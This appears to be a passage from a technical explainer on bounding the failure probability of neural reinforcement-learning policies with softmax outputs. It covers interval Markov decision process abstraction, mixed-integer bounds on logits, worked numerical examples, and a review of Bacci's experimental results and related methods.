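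*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, deals with deterministic policies whose actuators malfunction with a known probability. Its method splits each region until the policy takes the same action throughout, so every transition has a single probability rather than a range. Splitting can't achieve this for a softmax policy, because its action probabilities usually vary within even a tiny region.

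### Building the model

The procedure assumes a policy network with ReLU units, a finite menu of actions, and a known environment with no randomness of its own. Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes it in detail:

1. Cover the starting states with polyhedra whose faces point in a fixed list of directions, called a template. Rectangles bound each state variable separately. Octagons also bound the sums and differences of pairs of variables.
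2. For each polyhedron, find the lowest and highest value of every logit.
3. Turn these values into a range of probability for each action.
4. If any range is wider than a threshold φ, split the polyhedron and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the pieces.
5. For each piece and each action, compute a polyhedron that encloses every possible next state, and attach the action's probability range to that transition. If two actions lead to the same polyhedron, add their ranges.
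6. Repeat until the model covers the horizon. Count a polyhedron as failed if any part of it is unsafe.
7. Compute the highest failure probability that any choice of pieces, and of probabilities within the ranges, can produce.

If a new polyhedron lies entirely inside one already in the model, the analysis can use the existing one instead. This merging keeps the model small but can loosen the bound.

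Step 2 uses mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints with some variables restricted to whole numbers. With a binary variable b and a constant M larger than any value in the network, two constraints exactly describe a ReLU with input v and output z:

0 ≤ z − v ≤ M · b
0 ≤ z ≤ M · (1 − b)

If b is 0, then z equals v and v can't be negative. If b is 1, then z is 0 and v can't be positive. Softmax has no such linear description, so the programs bound the logits instead of the probabilities. A policy with n actions requires 2n programs for each polyhedron.

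### From logits to probabilities

Dividing the softmax formula through by the action's own exponential gives

p_j = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(z_i − z_j)), summing over the other actions i

This probability rises with the action's own logit and falls with every other logit. If each logit z_i lies between l_i and u_i, the highest possible probability therefore combines the action's own logit at its maximum with all the others at their minimum:

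highest p_j = exp(u_j) / (exp(u_j) + Σ exp(l_i))
lowest p_j = exp(l_j) / (exp(l_j) + Σ exp(u_i))

For example, take a steeper version of the three-action policy, with logits 5x for action −1, 0 for action 0 and −5x for action 1, and the region from x = 0.1 to x = 0.3. The first logit lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the last between −1.5 and −0.5. The formulas give these ranges:

| Action | Computed range | True range |
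|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.506 to 0.786 | 0.506 to 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.164 to 0.348 | 0.175 to 0.307 |
| 1 | 0.039 to 0.186 | 0.039 to 0.186 |

The range for action 0 is too wide because the analysis bounds each logit separately. A probability of 0.348 would require the first logit to be 0.5, which happens at x = 0.1, and the last to be −1.5, which happens at x = 0.3. For the other two actions, all the extreme logits occur at the same x.

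The preprint by Bacci and Parker and the thesis by Bacci both print a different formula. Its upper bound sets every other logit to 1 − l_i instead of l_i, which does not follow from the monotonicity of softmax. In the example, this gives action 0 an upper bound of 0.067, below the lowest probability it ever has. The analogous lower bound is 0.164, which exceeds the upper bound. A valid IMDP cannot contain such an interval, so the formula is probably a misprint and not what the software computed. The published results are valid bounds only if the software used a sound formula.

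### Tightening the probability ranges

The simplest improvement is to bound the differences between logits. Suppose a policy has two actions with logits 10x + 1 and 10x. For x between 0.1 and 0.3, separate bounds on the logits allow the first action any probability from 0.27 to 0.95. But the difference is always 1, so the true probability is 0.73 everywhere in the region. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from bounds on these differences.

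A mixed-integer program can bound the difference between two logits as easily as a single logit. With two actions, bounding the difference gives an exact probability range and requires two programs, while bounding each logit separately requires four. Both methods require six programs for three actions, but for ten actions, bounding all pairwise differences requires 90 programs, compared with 20 for the individual logits.

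Differences don't help with action 0 in the main example, because its own logit is constant. The remaining error comes from letting the other two logits vary independently. Wei and colleagues reduce this error with bounds that are functions of the logits, so an optimiser can take into account which logits occur together. Write S for the denominator 1 + Σ exp(z_i − z_j), so that p = 1/S:

- For the lower bound, replace each exponential by its chord, the straight line between the ends of its range. The chord lies above the curve, so the sum C of the chords is at least S, and p is at least 1/C.
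- For the upper bound, let p_min and p_max be the constant bounds from before. The chord of 1/S then gives p ≤ p_max + p_min − p_max · p_min · S.

In the example, C is largest at x = 0.3, where the chords meet the curves, so the lower bound becomes 0.175, which is exact. The upper bound falls from 0.348 to 0.326. A second version, using the logarithm of S, lowers the upper bound to 0.318. Wei and colleagues prove that this version is never looser than the first, and in their tests on random inputs it roughly halved the average error.

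An IMDP needs only the highest value of each probability, which can also be found more directly by minimising S, because the probability is highest where S is lowest. S is a convex function of the logits, and minimising it gives the exact upper bound of 0.307 here. With a ReLU network, the optimiser must either keep the binary variables, which is slow, or relax the ReLUs, which adds some error. The chords are more useful for the lower bound, because maximising a convex function is generally hard.

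Wei and colleagues tested their bounds on image and text classifiers, not on policies. For one image network, a linear version of the bounds certified 71.6% of test images against small perturbations, compared with 30.0% for earlier linear bounds. The full convex version took about 92 seconds per image on ensembles of five networks. At that speed, one optimisation for each of 10,000 regions would take more than ten days. However, policy networks are often smaller, and the researchers used a general-purpose solver without tuning it for the problem.

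### Choosing the worst probabilities

Once the model is complete, the analysis works backwards from the horizon. At each region, it chooses the probabilities within the ranges that make failure most likely, subject to their sum being 1. Suppose that in the example the chance of failing later is 0.01 after action −1, 0.02 after action 0 and 0.10 after action 1:

1. Give every action its lowest probability: 0.506, 0.164 and 0.039. This leaves 0.290 to distribute.
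2. Raise the most dangerous action to its upper bound. Action 1 goes to 0.186, which leaves 0.143.
3. Give the rest to the next most dangerous action. Action 0 goes to 0.307.

The worst-case failure probability is 0.506 × 0.01 + 0.307 × 0.02 + 0.186 × 0.10 = 0.030. The weights 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 are the policy's action probabilities at x = 0.1, so the loose upper bound on action 0 made no difference. The bound would matter if action 0 were the most dangerous, as it might be for a vehicle that has to swerve left or right around an obstacle. The calculation would then give action 0 a probability of 0.348, although the policy never takes it with a probability above 0.307.

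### Why the result is an upper bound

The theorem in the thesis states that, for any state s in a region R, the probability of failing within T steps from s is at most the model's worst-case probability of failing within T steps from R. Call this worst-case probability V_T(R). The proof is by induction on the number of steps:

1. With no steps left, only a state that has already failed counts. Any region containing such a state counts as failed too, so the claim holds.
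2. Suppose it holds for T − 1 steps. From s, the policy takes action a with probability π(a | s), and the system moves to a state inside the computed polyhedron R_a. The probability of failing from there is at most V_(T−1)(R_a).
3. The probability of failing from s is therefore at most Σ π(a | s) · V_(T−1)(R_a).
4. The probabilities π(a | s) lie within the recorded ranges and sum to 1, so they are among the choices that the worst-case calculation considers. Its maximum, V_T(R), is at least as large as the sum in step 3.

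The proof in the thesis differs at the last step. It uses the upper end of every range at once, but these usually add up to more than 1 (1.32 in the example above), so they are not a valid probability distribution. The policy's own probabilities are, and the theorem holds if the proof uses them instead.

The proof doesn't require the ranges to be tight. Looser ranges or larger polyhedra can only raise the bound.

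### The running example

Take the three-action policy of the previous section, with logits 3x, 0 and −3x. If the regions are intervals 0.1 wide, centred on multiples of 0.1, each action moves a region exactly onto itself or a neighbour. The model then has the same structure as the exact chain from 0.2, but it covers every start between −0.2 and 0.2. The bound on the failure probability over 50 steps depends on the width of the regions:

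| Regions | Safe regions | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 wide | 15 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 wide | 19 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| 0.01 wide | 199 | 2.2 × 10^-11 |
| single start at 0.2 | 19 | 1.7 × 10^-11 (exact) |

With regions 0.1 wide, the bound is about 12 times too high because, at every step, the worst case uses the probabilities at the region's edge nearest zero, where the policy pushes back least. An actual run can't stay at that edge of each region while drifting outwards and still reach the failure line as early as it does in the model.

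The first row treats the whole starting interval as a single region. One step to the right gives the region from −0.1 to 0.3, where the worst case can use the probabilities at −0.1. The policy pushes right there because the state is left of zero, but the model applies that push to a region that is already moving right. This makes the bound about 30 million times too high, even though no action's probability varies by more than 0.4 within any of these regions. A threshold of φ = 0.5, which Bacci used in some experiments, would leave all of them unsplit.

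### Splitting regions

Splitting narrows the probability ranges, but it also creates more successors to analyse. Bacci tries to get the largest reduction from each cut:

1. Draw random points inside the polyhedron and run the network on them. If the sampled probabilities of any action differ by more than φ, the polyhedron needs a split.
2. If they don't, compute the full range with the mixed-integer programs. Accept the polyhedron only if that range is within φ.
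3. To split, take the action with the widest sampled range and project the points onto each direction of the template.
4. For each direction, find the cut that best separates points with high probabilities from points with low ones, as measured by cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifiers. Use the best cut over all directions.

Sampling saves time without weakening the proof, because it can only cause extra splits. A minimum piece size prevents the method from cutting off very thin slices.

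The probability range for a path of T steps can exceed φ^T even when the range at every step is below φ, contrary to what the thesis argues. If an action's probability lies between 0.60 and 0.93 at each step, the range is 0.33 wide. The probability of taking that action seven times in a row then lies between 0.03 and 0.60, a range of 0.57, whereas 0.33^7 is 0.0004. A threshold that looks strict for one step can therefore leave a lot of uncertainty over a whole run.

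The splitting rule also ignores how close a region is to failure. A large region where the policy behaves uniformly is not split even if one corner is unsafe, and the whole region then counts as failed. The researchers' earlier method for deterministic policies split starting regions whose failure bound was too high, and Bacci suggests adding a similar rule here.

### Experimental results

Bacci trained policies with PPO on three tasks and ran the analysis on a four-core computer. In the first task, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing. These bounds cover 20 steps with φ = 0.1, for balls that start at a height between 5 and 9 with a velocity between −1 and 1:

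| Shape | Merging | Polyhedra | Failure bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rectangles | yes | 1,727 | 0.63 | 30 |
| rectangles | no | 18,890 | 0.006 | 91 |
| octagons | yes | 2,489 | 0.0 | 33 |
| octagons | no | 13,437 | 0.0 | 111 |

Octagons lower the bound from 0.63 to 0.0 in almost the same time, so the 0.63 is entirely due to overapproximation. Nearly all of the excess comes from merging, which made some rectangles large enough to contain most of the states visited later. When one of these rectangles touched the failure region, the analysis treated everything merged into it as dangerous.

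The 0.0 may be rounded. If it is exact, no sequence of actions leads to failure within 20 steps, and ordinary reachability analysis could have proved this without using the policy's probabilities.

In the second task, adaptive cruise control, a car has to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The bounds cover seven steps:

| Shape | φ | Merging | Polyhedra | Failure bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
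| rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 593 | 0.62 | 29 |
| octagons | 0.5 | yes | 801 | 0.12 | 30 |
| rectangles | 0.5 | no | 3,981 | 0.17 | 64 |
| octagons | 0.5 | no | 2,662 | 0.12 | 52 |
| rectangles | 0.33 | yes | 1,522 | 0.084 | 85 |
| octagons | 0.33 | yes | 1,415 | 0.078 | 60 |
| rectangles | 0.33 | no | 11,334 | 0.040 | 176 |
| octagons | 0.33 | no | 7,609 | 0.031 | 152 |

Assuming that every run used the same policy and starting states, the true failure probability is at most 0.031, so at least 0.59 of the loosest bound, 0.62, is inflation. Switching off merging lowers that bound to 0.17, the stricter threshold lowers it to 0.040, and octagons lower it to 0.031. It is unknown how much of the remaining 0.031 is inflation.

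Bacci also tried a template with directions adjusted to the policy's decision boundary. In one part of the state space, this template produced 25 pieces, compared with 450 for rectangles and 334 for octagons. But with merging and φ = 0.33, the failure bound rose to 0.47, because the large pieces absorbed many smaller ones. Without merging, the adjusted template gave a bound of 0.038 in 113 minutes, which was slightly looser than the octagon bound but faster to compute.

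The third task is to balance an inverted pendulum by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing. Rectangles with φ = 0.5 gave a failure bound of 0.057 over six steps, in 71 minutes with merging and 69 without. Runs with seven steps, or with octagons, exceeded the three-hour limit. Merging did not increase this bound, but the same threshold gave much looser results for cruise control, and no run with a stricter threshold is available for comparison.

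Bacci's tables list only upper bounds. A lower bound would show how much of these figures could be inflation, and finding one would take little computation. The environments are deterministic, so computing the exact failure probability from a single start requires following at most 3^6 = 729 action sequences for the pendulum, 2^7 = 128 for cruise control and about a million for the bouncing ball. The highest probability over many sampled starts is a lower bound on the worst case. For example, if one pendulum start failed with probability 0.05, at most 0.007 of the pendulum's upper bound would be inflation.

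### Longer horizons and larger networks

Gross and Spieker criticise these methods for scaling poorly to networks with many layers and neurons. Each ReLU adds a binary variable to every mixed-integer program, and the analysis solves several programs per region. Bacci found these programs orders of magnitude slower than the interval-based method used for deterministic policies. But the theorem needs only valid logit bounds, so an analyst can replace the exact programs with faster approximations. Marzari and colleagues list abstract interpretation and linear relaxation as scalable alternatives for bounding a policy's outputs.

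The number of regions grows with the horizon, and faster bounds on the network would not stop this. Even the interval-based method reached only seven steps, with about 160,000 states for its pendulum. An analysis of a deterministic policy can sometimes stop early because it finds a set of states that the system never leaves. Bacci considers this highly unlikely for a probabilistic policy, which always has some chance of taking each action.

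*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) removes the limit on the horizon, but its policies are deterministic and the randomness comes from the environment. States consist of bounded integers. The method groups states by which linear conditions they satisfy, then looks for the most dangerous behaviour in the grouped model. If real states can't follow the paths that make it dangerous, the method adds conditions that rule those paths out. Unlike Bacci's rule, this directs the splitting towards regions that affect the failure bound.

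The method also gives a lower bound on the failure probability, so the gap between the bounds shows how much the upper bound could overestimate it. For a policy that stacks four blocks and has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the method placed the failure probability between 0.17 and 0.19 in about two hours. It finished 16 of 32 test cases within the limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In several of the unfinished cases, the bounds were still 0.1 and 1 when the run ended.

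Moving the random choice of action into the environment isn't enough to apply the method to a softmax policy, because the environment's probabilities must be constant and softmax probabilities change with the state. Vinzent and colleagues describe research on verifying neural policies in probabilistic settings as scarce. For policies that choose actions at random, they cite only finite-horizon work, by Bacci and Parker and by Yang and colleagues (2025).
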